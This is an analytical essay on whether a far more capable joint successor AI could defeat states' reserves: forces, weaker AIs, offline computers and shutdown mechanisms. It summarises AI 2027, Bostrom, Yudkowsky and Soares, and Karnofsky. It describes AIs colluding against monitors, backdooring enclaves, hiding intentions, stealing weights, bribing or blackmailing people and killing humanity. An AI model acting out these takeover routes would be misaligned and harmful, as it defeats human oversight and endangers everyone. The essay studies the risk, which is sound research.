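# Could one far more capable AI defeat the reserves held by many states?

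## What the question is and the terms it uses

Some plans for ending the competition over advanced AI would have the rival powers jointly build one AI and hand authority to it as part of a settlement. This successor AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. To guard against that, the powers could keep reserves, meaning whatever stays outside the successor's control for use against it: armed forces, weaker AIs, offline computers, shutdown mechanisms, people and supplies. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much protection reserves would give. One argument is that they would give none, because an AI far enough ahead in capability could defeat all the reserves combined, however many states held them.

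### A joint successor that goes wrong

*AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case almost month by month. The scenario has two endings, and the joint successor appears in the one called the race ending. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a misaligned AI named Agent-4. A committee of company and government officials sees warning signs but votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its replacement, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. China's leading AI is a few months behind and is also misaligned.

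In December 2027 of the story, the humans still hold several reserves. Officials have agreed on a system for emergency shutdown of any datacentre where something suspicious turns up. Three older models, Agents 2, 3 and 4, monitor Agent-5. Copies of Agent-5 that handle classified work run in separate secure enclaves, the nearest thing in the story to offline computers. The armed forces have their nuclear weapons, and people can do far more in the physical world than the AI can. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup at this point. The reserves deter it for now because the humans could probably still shut it down, and a failed attempt might let them stop it for good or set it back a long time.

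In the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine, nearly all of these reserves are gone by 2030, and few were lost in battle. Agents 2 and 3 are not capable enough to understand what they are monitoring, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. It also built backdoors into the copies in the enclaves. Nobody uses the shutdown system, because by mid-2028 officials almost always take Agent-5's advice. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing, and both sides give AI control of more of their forces. The scenario's weapons include a few thousand undersea drones that trail enemy nuclear submarines and could attack them all at once, which would remove a country's second strike, its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. By the end of 2028, new factories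 are producing a million robots a month, which ends the humans' physical advantage.

Then, in 2029, the two AIs propose a peace. They design a joint successor, Consensus-1, and the hardware it runs on. Consensus-1 is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Under international monitoring, America replaces every chip that was running Agent-5, and China does something similar. The compromise is real, but it is between the two misaligned AIs, which would rather not fight each other. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both and has no rival. It waits for an unusually long time by human standards. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

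Submarine crews are the only military people in that last scene, and nobody fires a missile. This makes the ending a poor test of whether intact reserves could beat an AI. The states had given away their weapons, their chips and much of their government before Consensus-1 existed, and Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance of human control at the end of 2027. The story does show a believable way to lose reserves without a fight, but it is fiction, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare forecasting this stretch of it to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has also objected that the story's defenders barely improve while the AI races ahead. The dates, at least, no longer look outlandish. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the same people,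 now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down.

### Decisive advantage, and advantages that fall short of it

By 2030, Consensus-1 has a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 78), a book about AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains. An AI has a decisive strategic advantage when it reaches "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for it to achieve "complete world domination". If it then uses the advantage to rule, the result is what Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005)TERMS a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy.

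The advantage is always relative to an opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The American monopoly on the atom bomb after 1945 is a harder case that people still argue about. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, two participants disagreed about how much damage the Soviet Union could have absorbed. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. The other replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing a huge part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942.

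The outcome also depends on how prepared the world is. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, which was completely unprepared for one. He said he would be surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible.

A decisive strategic advantage is defined relative to the opposition, which here includes the reserves. So anyone who starts by assuming that the successor will have one has already assumed that the reserves will lose. To support the claim that reserves are futile, they would need to show that the capability gap (how much better the successor is than the reserves and their holders at planning, research, hacking, persuasion and war) is wide enough to overcome these particular reserves.

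Doing terrible damage is easier than achieving domination, which the EA Forum entry suggests may require being safe from any present or future attack. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, therefore added a weaker term, "major strategic advantage". An AI has one when its advantages are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. The AI need not be superintelligent, because skill at one dangerous thing, such as biological warfare, could be enough. How much skill it needs depends on how good the world's defences are. Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal.

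States' reserves might be strong enough to deny an AI any chance of ruling the world, but the AI could still kill hundreds of millions of people before the states shut it down.

Later writers have also changed the meaning of the stronger term, "decisive strategic advantage". *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what experts expect from AI and found that many use the term for the ability to neutralise all opponents at low cost and little risk. Bostrom's wording doesn't mention cost. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger Pimpale, narrows the term differently. It requires that the actor be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development, and plausibly be willing to do so. On this view, a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity is no use to a democracy, though a terrorist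 group might be willing to use it. An AI that doesn't need people would have even fewer methods ruled out.

### What the reserves are and what each depends on

Each kind of reserve has its own ways of failing.

| Reserve | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Armed forces, nuclear weapons included | Weapons that survive the first blow; orders that still reach the crews; crews who trust those orders; knowledge of where the AI's hardware is |
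| Weaker AIs | Loyalty to their holders; enough skill to spot or counter what the successor does; chips and power to run on |
| Offline computers | Hardware and software without a hidden backdoor; people who can get useful work out of them while staying disconnected |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Reach over every place where the AI runs; somebody willing to use them; no copies of the AI elsewhere |
| People and supplies in bunkers, at sea or in remote places | Food, energy and medicine for as long as the danger lasts; concealment, or a location that is not worth the trouble of attacking |

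Having many reserves helps only if they do not all depend on the same thing. Twenty states might each keep an offline computing centre but all buy their processors from the same manufacturer. A flaw in those processors would be a shared failure, meaning a single cause that disables many reserves at once. *AI 2027* describes a version of this in which the officials who could order a shutdown and the officers who command the weapons all take advice from the same AI.

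### What it would mean for a reserve to work

Suppose that one submarine with nuclear missiles is still hidden after a misaligned successor has made its first attack. Has the reserve worked?

If the aim is to defeat the AI, the missiles would probably fail. They could wreck some datacentres, but to end the threat they would have to destroy or disable every place where the AI runs, or give people elsewhere time to do so. That might be possible if the AI were confined to a few known sites, but it is hard to imagine if the AI had factories on every continent.

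A government might settle for survival, meaning that some population lives on beyond the AI's reach with no hope of winning. The submarine does badly by this standard because its crew must surface when the food runs out. A stocked, isolated settlement would do better, provided the AI never has a use for the land. The bunkers in *AI 2027* fail because Consensus-1 eventually finds a use for all land.

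Deterrence is different again, because the submarine has to prevent the attack. It does so only if the AI expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. Pimpale writes that in the nuclear case such a threat requires leaders who are able and willing to strike back, weapons that survive to do it, and damage that the attacker cares about. An AI indifferent to human life would not care about the loss of a city, but it might care a good deal about chips, power stations and its own continued operation. Deterrence can also be temporary. In the scenario, it held in December 2027, and Agent-5 used the time to dismantle the deterrent.

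The holders might also use the reserve to bargain for terms. An AI that was confident of winning could still prefer to leave people some territory, or a share of future resources, if a war would damage things it wanted. To get such a deal, the holders would need a threat they could credibly carry out and credibly call off, and some reason to think the AI would keep the bargain once the threat had lost its force. One submarine seems to give them some leverage, but not much.

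Much of the apparent disagreement about reserves comes from people applying different standards. Someone who calls reserves futile because they think humans would lose any war with a superintelligence can agree with someone who calls them useful because they think a superintelligence would make concessions to avoid the war. Differing definitions of "decisive strategic advantage" add to the confusion. In Bostrom's sense, an AI can have such an advantage and still suffer ruinous losses by using it, which leaves room for deterrence and bargaining. Amadori and colleagues describe a usage in which the AI must be able to use the advantage with little loss, which rules out both by definition. Pimpale says explicitly that an advantage is not decisive if retaliation can deter its use.

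### Why a joint successor differs from a race

In an ordinary race, each power has its own advanced AI. If one AI turns on its makers, another of roughly similar strength may have reasons to oppose it. But the powers behind a joint successor may have agreed not to build a rival, which would leave the reserves without an equal AI to support them. Bostrom described the general problem in 2005. If a single state goes bad, other states can overtake or invade it and its people can leave, but if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

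Whether a rival AI protects humans depends on whose side it is on, though. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs had different goals but still struck a deal at humanity's expense. In a later scenario by the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), humans keep a quarter of space because an aligned AI of nearly equal strength negotiates for them.

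Having no rival also affects when an AI would attack. Sotala describes two AIs, each of which could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it prepared for long enough. Because the other might move first, each has an incentive to act early, perhaps with only a slim chance of success. Reserves are most likely to stop an attack that is early and clumsy. A joint successor has no such competitor. Unless humans are about to discover it or shut it down, it can wait until it is nearly certain to win, as Consensus-1 does.

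The agreement itself may also undermine the reserves. A side note in *AI 2027* describes how two powers that do not trust each other could switch to a jointly designed AI. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI and all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either side could hide datacentres running forbidden AIs, but once most of its systems run the new model, the treaty requires those systems to track down the hidden datacentres. The note assumes that people have learned to align a superintelligence. If they have not, the same provision gives a misaligned successor a legal mandate to search for whatever its makers kept in reserve.

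The powers could avoid that by declaring their reserves openly and writing them into the treaty, which racing rivals would find much harder to do. The successor would then know about the reserves too. And if the treaty forbade anyone to improve the weaker AIs in a declared reserve, the successor would keep advancing while the AIs meant to check it stayed as they were at the signing.

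## The case that reserves are futile

If a successor kept improving while the AIs meant to check it did not, it would eventually be far more capable than them and everyone else. Most of the case that the states' reserves could not save them at that point is in two books, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. The second book has a long online supplement that answers objections. Neither book is about reserves kept under a treaty, so applying their reasoning to that case requires piecing arguments together.

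### Covert preparation and the open strike

*Superintelligence 8* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's sixth chapter, lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology (including weapons and surveillance) and making money. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of global civilisation combined. That includes the reserves, so an AI with the hacking superpower is by definition better at hacking than every state's cyber forces and every weaker AI put together. An AI need not start with all six abilities, since one that is good at AI research could give itself others.

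Bostrom describes the takeover in stages. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it eventually does most of that work alone and becomes strongly superintelligent. In the next stage, which Bostrom calls covert preparation, the AI works out a robust plan for its long-term goals. It may hide its intentions so that the programmers don't shut it down, according to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the book. If it needs to escape their control, it does so at this stage, while still seeming friendly. It acts openly only once it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide. Bostrom suggests that this last stage might begin with a strike that kills people and destroys any automated systems able to put up intelligent opposition, using weapons the AI had secretly developed and positioned. Those systems would include weaker AIs kept in reserve.

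Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story over three chapters, about an AI named Sable. Jakub Kraus (2025) summarizes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book for the legal and security site Lawfare. Sable gets around its guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic, and only afterwards improves itself into a true superintelligence. So even an AI that isn't yet overwhelmingly ahead could benefit from acting in secret first.

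A joint successor would need to gain fewer resources than Sable. Bostrom's fifth chapter is partly about how one project could pull ahead of the whole world, which is hard from a small base. One figure raised in Grace's reading group was that a team with a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everybody else. Christiano pointed out that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. A successor given authority by the great powers would start from a larger base, with whatever factories, networks and laboratories they put under its control.

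### Five premises

An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, boils the sixth chapter down to one premise: a superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control. A government with submarines and an offline computing centre might reasonably ask why that should be true of its own resources. Spelled out for reserves, the case goes like this:

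1. The successor understands the reserves better than the people who hold them.
2. It chooses when to move, and it behaves well until it expects to win.
3. It needs one route past the reserves, while the defenders must close all of them.
4. The defenders do not know about some of the routes.
5. Adding reserves of a kind that the states already have closes no new route.

It would follow that the successor wins whenever it decides to, however many states have kept something back.

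In the supplement's *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why good behaviour during a test proves so little. Trying out a co-worker named Bob as mock dictator of a town would be a poor test of whether to make him dictator of the country, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. A successor AI under test could also still be stopped, so its good conduct would be as consistent with patient misalignment as with alignment.

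*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay on the EA Forum, calls the imbalance between attack and defence the "many-to-one" problem and suggests that it is why offence has often won historically. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity, facing attacks by routes it can't foresee, to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern military. More sentries and better horses would not have helped the regiment against aircraft. The supplement discusses one technology, engineering at the scale of biological molecules, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*.

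Adding more reserves of the same kind may not help much. Another EA Forum post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, imagines all the world's chess grandmasters agreeing on one move a day against the program AlphaZero. The writer would bet a life's savings on AlphaZero winning a hundred games before the humans won one. Nobody has played this match, but one reason to expect that result is that the hundredth grandmaster probably overlooks much the same things as the first.

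### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess also supplies the best-known reply to people who ask exactly how the AI would win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky considers a weak player who calls Garry Kasparov a great one. The weak player can't predict Kasparov's next move, and would guess the same move for any lesser grandmaster, but can predict that the game will end in a position Kasparov has won. A forecaster can spread probability thinly over millions of possible games and still put 99% of it on the games that Kasparov wins. In the supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* makes the same point about the chess engine Stockfish 17 and extends it to AIs acting in the real world, arguing that as they get smarter, their actions become harder to predict while it becomes easier to predict that they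 will achieve their goals.

Yudkowsky is fairly careful about when someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident of arriving because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets.

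A misaligned successor might meet similar conditions. Its makers would not know exactly what it wanted, but Bostrom argues that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and prevent interference, and disarming the reserves would help it do both. We are assuming that it plans well. Understanding the reserves corresponds to knowing the streets.

The airport story also assumes that a road exists. However well the friend plans, he can't drive to an island without a bridge, and Stockfish with a lone king would lose to a competent amateur with a king and a queen. Chess players start with equal forces, so skill usually decides the game. States keep reserves to make the starting position unequal. The chess argument shows that we can predict a win without listing the moves, but it can't show that the AI's starting position is winnable.

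### What each premise needs

Understanding the reserves takes information as well as intelligence. Even a brilliant strategist doesn't know where a submarine is without a sensor nearby. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to frustrate even a superintelligence's attempts to hunt down submarines and mobile launchers or to build a leak-proof missile shield. Prediction may have limits too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that most specific forecasts fail in chaotic systems, so extra intelligence is worth less there. A frightened cabinet's decision on a particular night could be just as hard to forecast. But AI Impacts adds that the statistics of some chaotic systems remain predictable, and an AI that knew what frightened cabinets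 usually do could prepare for the likely cases. If the successor also scheduled the navy's repairs and advised its admirals, it would have to deduce little. The premise looks right for reserves that depend on systems the successor runs, but it is much weaker for equipment the successor has never touched.

The AI can choose when to act only if it goes unnoticed and nothing forces it to act sooner. According to a Spectator piece on the book, Yudkowsky and Soares think a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. The piece adds that an AI that had to trick or bribe people would be vulnerable, since they could still shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people with a good enough theory of AI cognition might try to read an AI's intentions before it acts, but they doubt that such a theory would work the first time it mattered.

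Physical delays would not necessarily spoil the plan. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that thinking a thousand times faster doesn't produce technology a thousand times faster. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. They expect a superintelligence to shorten that hour too, by designing better experiments and needing fewer of them. The dispute about speed hardly matters for an AI that can wait unnoticed, because it could spend ten years building factories if its neighbours welcomed them.

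Needing only one route past the reserves helps the AI less than it seems to, because every step of that route has to work. The AI must find the submarines, corrupt the offline computers, keep officials calm and survive any retaliation. The defenders must stop every plan, but they can stop any given plan by breaking one step. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the whole plan works about 35% of the time. An AI that could try five such plans in turn, each independent of the others, would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. If the first failure exposes the AI and gets it shut down, its chance stays near 35%. Hackers can usually fail in private and try again, but an AI that botched an attack on a nuclear-armed state probably could not. The AI gets the full benefit of having many routes only if it can probe in secret or tell beforehand which plan will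 work.

Few people would deny that unknown routes exist, but the argument needs at least one that is physically possible, leads past these particular reserves and is within the AI's reach before anyone stops it. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* argues that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but neglected how difficult specific technologies would be to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, defining it concretely, and then stating assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. Nobody can assess the claim that some unknown weapon would defeat hidden submarines this way until somebody says what the weapon is. The defenders also can't simply cut the successor off if they want any use out of it. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any channel through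 which an AI can affect the world also lets it do harm.

The bet about the grandmasters is slightly misleading for reserves of the same kind, because extra grandmasters add advice rather than force. An extra queen adds force, which can make up for a good deal of skill, although the discussion under *When Do Brains Beat Brawn in Chess?* describes a newer engine that does extremely well after giving up its own queen. A tenth hidden submarine is like another queen if the AI must find each boat separately, but like another grandmaster if one trick finds them all.

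More reserves could even help the AI. Members of Grace's group argued about whether the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires had a decisive advantage, given the diseases they carried and the local rebels who joined them. Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that an AI would have local help too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a third world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. Such a plan would be easier if twenty suspicious governments each held an arsenal.

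### A large gap and a long wait

The conclusion follows only if the successor is far ahead in the abilities that decide conflicts and can also wait undetected. It could meet either condition without meeting the other.

An AI could be far better than any human at mathematics but only somewhat better than a good intelligence service at finding submarines or persuading generals to switch sides. In a review that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and a man to a man and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if they are more like an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are much cleverer than mice but do not control them.

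Suppose the capability gap is arbitrarily large but the AI can't wait, perhaps because an inspection is due next month. It has to act while it still depends on human technicians and power stations, and before it has had time to undermine the reserves. It might still win, but its victory no longer follows from the argument. An AI that has a modest lead and can wait indefinitely may never reach a point where it expects to win, because the reserves may improve as fast as it does unless the treaty has frozen them.

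The draft treaty in the supplement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines a superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Like "decisive strategic advantage", this definition assumes the outcome, so the dispute becomes whether a particular successor meets it. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was more guarded on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He described a superintelligence as being as far above people as people are above ants, and said that whoever had it would "in principle, probably have a decisive advantage over all other actors".

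Bostrom also hedged his conclusion that a superintelligence would probably reshape the Earth's resources to suit its own goals. He made exceptions for a world that contained its intellectual peers, or in which humans had arranged effective safety measures in advance. Reserves that the powers set up before handing over authority are an attempt at such measures. Bostrom's conclusion leaves open whether they would work, so the rest of the case for futility depends on the five premises.

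### "It will find a way"

Some readers lose patience with this argument because any defence they propose gets the same answer. They are told that a superintelligence would find a way around it, and no defence could ever count against that claim. In 2014 the philosopher John Danaher predicted on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that critics would target the forms of reasoning in Bostrom's case for doom. Bostrom does invite the complaint when he says that a superintelligence would not adopt a plan so stupid that even present-day humans can foresee its failure. On this view, showing that a particular plan would fail shows only that the AI would choose another.

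In an essay carried by the SSC Podcast (2025), Scott Alexander describes skeptics who point out that the feats in the wilder scenarios may be physically impossible, however intelligent the AI is. People who propose these scenarios answer that everything looks impossible to somebody who is not clever enough. For example, a chimp in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

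The usual defence is that the same objection applies to predictions about any stronger opponent. A novice playing Stockfish can't name the line that will beat them, and would be foolish to take comfort from that. The claim that Stockfish will find a way to win is correct, even though refuting any particular line doesn't refute the claim. This seems a good reply as far as it goes, since an argument isn't defective merely for naming no moves.

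But people believe Stockfish is stronger because of the results of an enormous number of games, not because somebody reasoned about it, and they would change their minds if it started losing. No comparable record exists for one AI against the combined reserves of many states. The chimp example has the same weakness, since it comes from a contest whose winner everyone already knows. Humans have also felt safe behind plenty of barriers that did hold.

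Evidence could still show that the futility argument is wrong. People could measure how far ahead an AI is at hacking or persuasion when its opponents have weaker AIs to help them. They could also run exercises to see whether monitors catch a model that is preparing something. If the gap turned out to be small where it mattered, or the monitors turned out to be good, the argument would lose a premise. It becomes irrefutable only if its defenders answer every such result by saying they meant a more capable AI. They would then be back to the definition in the draft treaty and no longer talking about a successor that the powers might actually build.

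### The Lawfare review

Kraus makes a related complaint about the book, arguing that the danger depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Kraus writes that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could strengthen the obstacles that Sable gets past in the story. Developers could take it seriously when a model starts thinking in a language they can't interpret. AI companies could guard their weights better, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Developers could also use cheap, fast language models to check a stronger AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Nearly all of these measures target the covert phase, where the futility argument is weakest.

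Kraus also finds the world around Sable too inattentive. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no meaningful regulation exists. Intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus thinks these assumptions are already unrealistic, and would be even less realistic in a world where AI had reached Sable's level. This criticism seems fair, though a more watchful world would still have to catch an AI that is good at hiding.

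The objection most relevant to reserves is that a superintelligence may be outnumbered. Kraus argues that by the time one exists, it may share the world with billions of humans and billions of highly competent AI agents, many of which would not want any single agent to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their supplement that people would not know how to steer any of those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that the agents might collude with one another and leave humans out. They add that a scheme in which several superintelligences police each other could be tested for real only once. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

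Buterin, responding to *AI 2027*, wanted individuals to have AIs that run on their own machines and are explicitly loyal to them. Kokotajlo answered, in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that in the race ending humanity never learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. This matters a lot to states that keep weaker AIs in reserve, because if they can't make a more capable successor loyal, they need some reason to think they had more success with the reserves. They may have one, since a weaker AI is easier to test and its holders can keep it away from the successor. But an older model that has behaved well for years may never have had a real opportunity to behave otherwise.

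## The case that reserves matter only for a time

Other writers agree that an AI could defeat everyone else combined, but doubt that it would need a brilliant plan. They expect it to win much as a large country beats a small one, with more workers, more money and better equipment. It would have to acquire these first, and people may still be able to stop it while it does.

### Winning by numbers

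Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He mentions Bostrom's superpowers but argues that the danger doesn't depend on them. He imagines AIs only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely from a computer, and asks what would happen if they coordinated to overthrow humanity. He leaves their motives for other essays.

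Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough machines to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky, adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. If the training took a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies throughout the following year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reservists, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money to rent more machines, or find ways to run more copies on the machines they had.

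Counts like this are very rough. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that the company could deploy about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do. OpenAI's models were producing around 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, which is equivalent to 80 million workers if each token is equivalent to a token of human thought. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks with known human completion times gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000.

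The supply of hardware has grown quickly since Karnofsky wrote. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If all of them were used as intensively as Epoch AI assumed OpenAI's were, they could run roughly 50 million of Karnofsky's copies. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, and two more years at that pace would be enough to run more than 300 million copies. The world's chips together might therefore be able to run Karnofsky's army before long, though no single company could do so today.

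Karnofsky accepts that if the AIs openly turned on humanity while running on other people's computers, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers were. So the AIs would first need a safe base, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into buying land and servers for them. The authorities would have trouble recognising the site because it would legally be human property. The AIs might instead stay on a company's own servers and fake the evidence of what they were doing, or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had weapons, outsiders might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

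Several of these routes involve hacking, and for those Karnofsky relied on a general impression that security holes are common and that competent people can find many of them. The evidence is better now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

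A joint successor could skip much of this work because the powers would already have given it a base. Restricting all other AIs wouldn't necessarily help either. Karnofsky uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world that limits human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers. An AI that escaped there would find plenty of machines to rent and few other AIs competing for them.

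Karnofsky answers the usual objections. When asked what AIs could do without bodies, he says we would worry about a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions start fighting quite suddenly, once they see a chance of winning together. If AIs deserve rights, he would welcome a compromise, but he wouldn't count on one from AIs that could defeat us entirely.

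Karnofsky's weakest reply is to the objection that many companies and governments will have AIs, which will balance one another. He says the outcome depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans, provided that the AIs are willing to coordinate against us. But he assumed their coordination at the start, so his reply can't show that a state's reserve AIs would side with the successor. If they stayed loyal to the state, they would add to the humans' numbers and resources.

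### How a short lead can become decisive

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that AIs that need to build up their strength might not need much time to do so. He was considering a soft takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it and change resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, his 2021 correction of the argument, lays out its steps. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could probably have conquered them. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a secretive project might keep one for a few years.

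Kokotajlo's example was Germany in 1939, transported back to fight the entire world of 1910. One commenter replied that the German tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. Kokotajlo thought the Germans would have conquered western Europe first and used its industry. A successor could have much the same problem in its first months, when reserves have their best chance. It could have designs far better than anyone else's but only the factories and power stations that people had already built.

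Kokotajlo was borrowing Christiano's view of takeoff, but Christiano objected that a project that kept its inventions secret instead of selling them would earn less. It could then buy less computing power and fewer of other people's inventions, and would fall behind competitors that traded. But he was talking about companies. He agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. A successor backed by several great powers looks more like a major power than a company.

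Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in his argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public discoveries help every project, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would therefore be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a company responsible for 30% of the important research at the start could probably get far enough ahead.

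The correction helps only states that keep improving their reserve AIs, because a frozen AI falls another year behind every year regardless.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), by Tom Davidson, considers a world in which bigger economies grow faster because they can turn output into more AI and robot labour. A country with more than half the world's output could then outgrow the rest without attacking anyone. A successor AI could follow the same path, giving states no occasion to use reserves meant to answer an attack. Davidson found one objection fairly convincing, that the countries behind could copy what the leader invents. Stopping them would take a large, coordinated effort.

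In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that people copy at human speed, and that if one side's AIs were making progress 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be like 50 years of military technology. Davidson asked why copying wouldn't speed up too if both sides had clever AIs. Kokotajlo agreed that it would if the AIs were about equally good, but he was thinking of a leader with superintelligence and followers without it. He added that even followers whose AI was only six months behind might take so long to work out how a product was made that it could be obsolete by then. Davidson found this plausible, but thought that companies with something the leader needed, such as the Dutch maker of chip-making machines ASML, could bargain for a large share of the gains.

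### A reserve frozen at signing

Suppose that when the powers sign the treaty, their reserve AIs are as capable as the successor, and that the treaty then freezes the reserve AIs. If the successor's effective capability doubles every six months, it is 4 times as capable as the reserve AIs after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after four.

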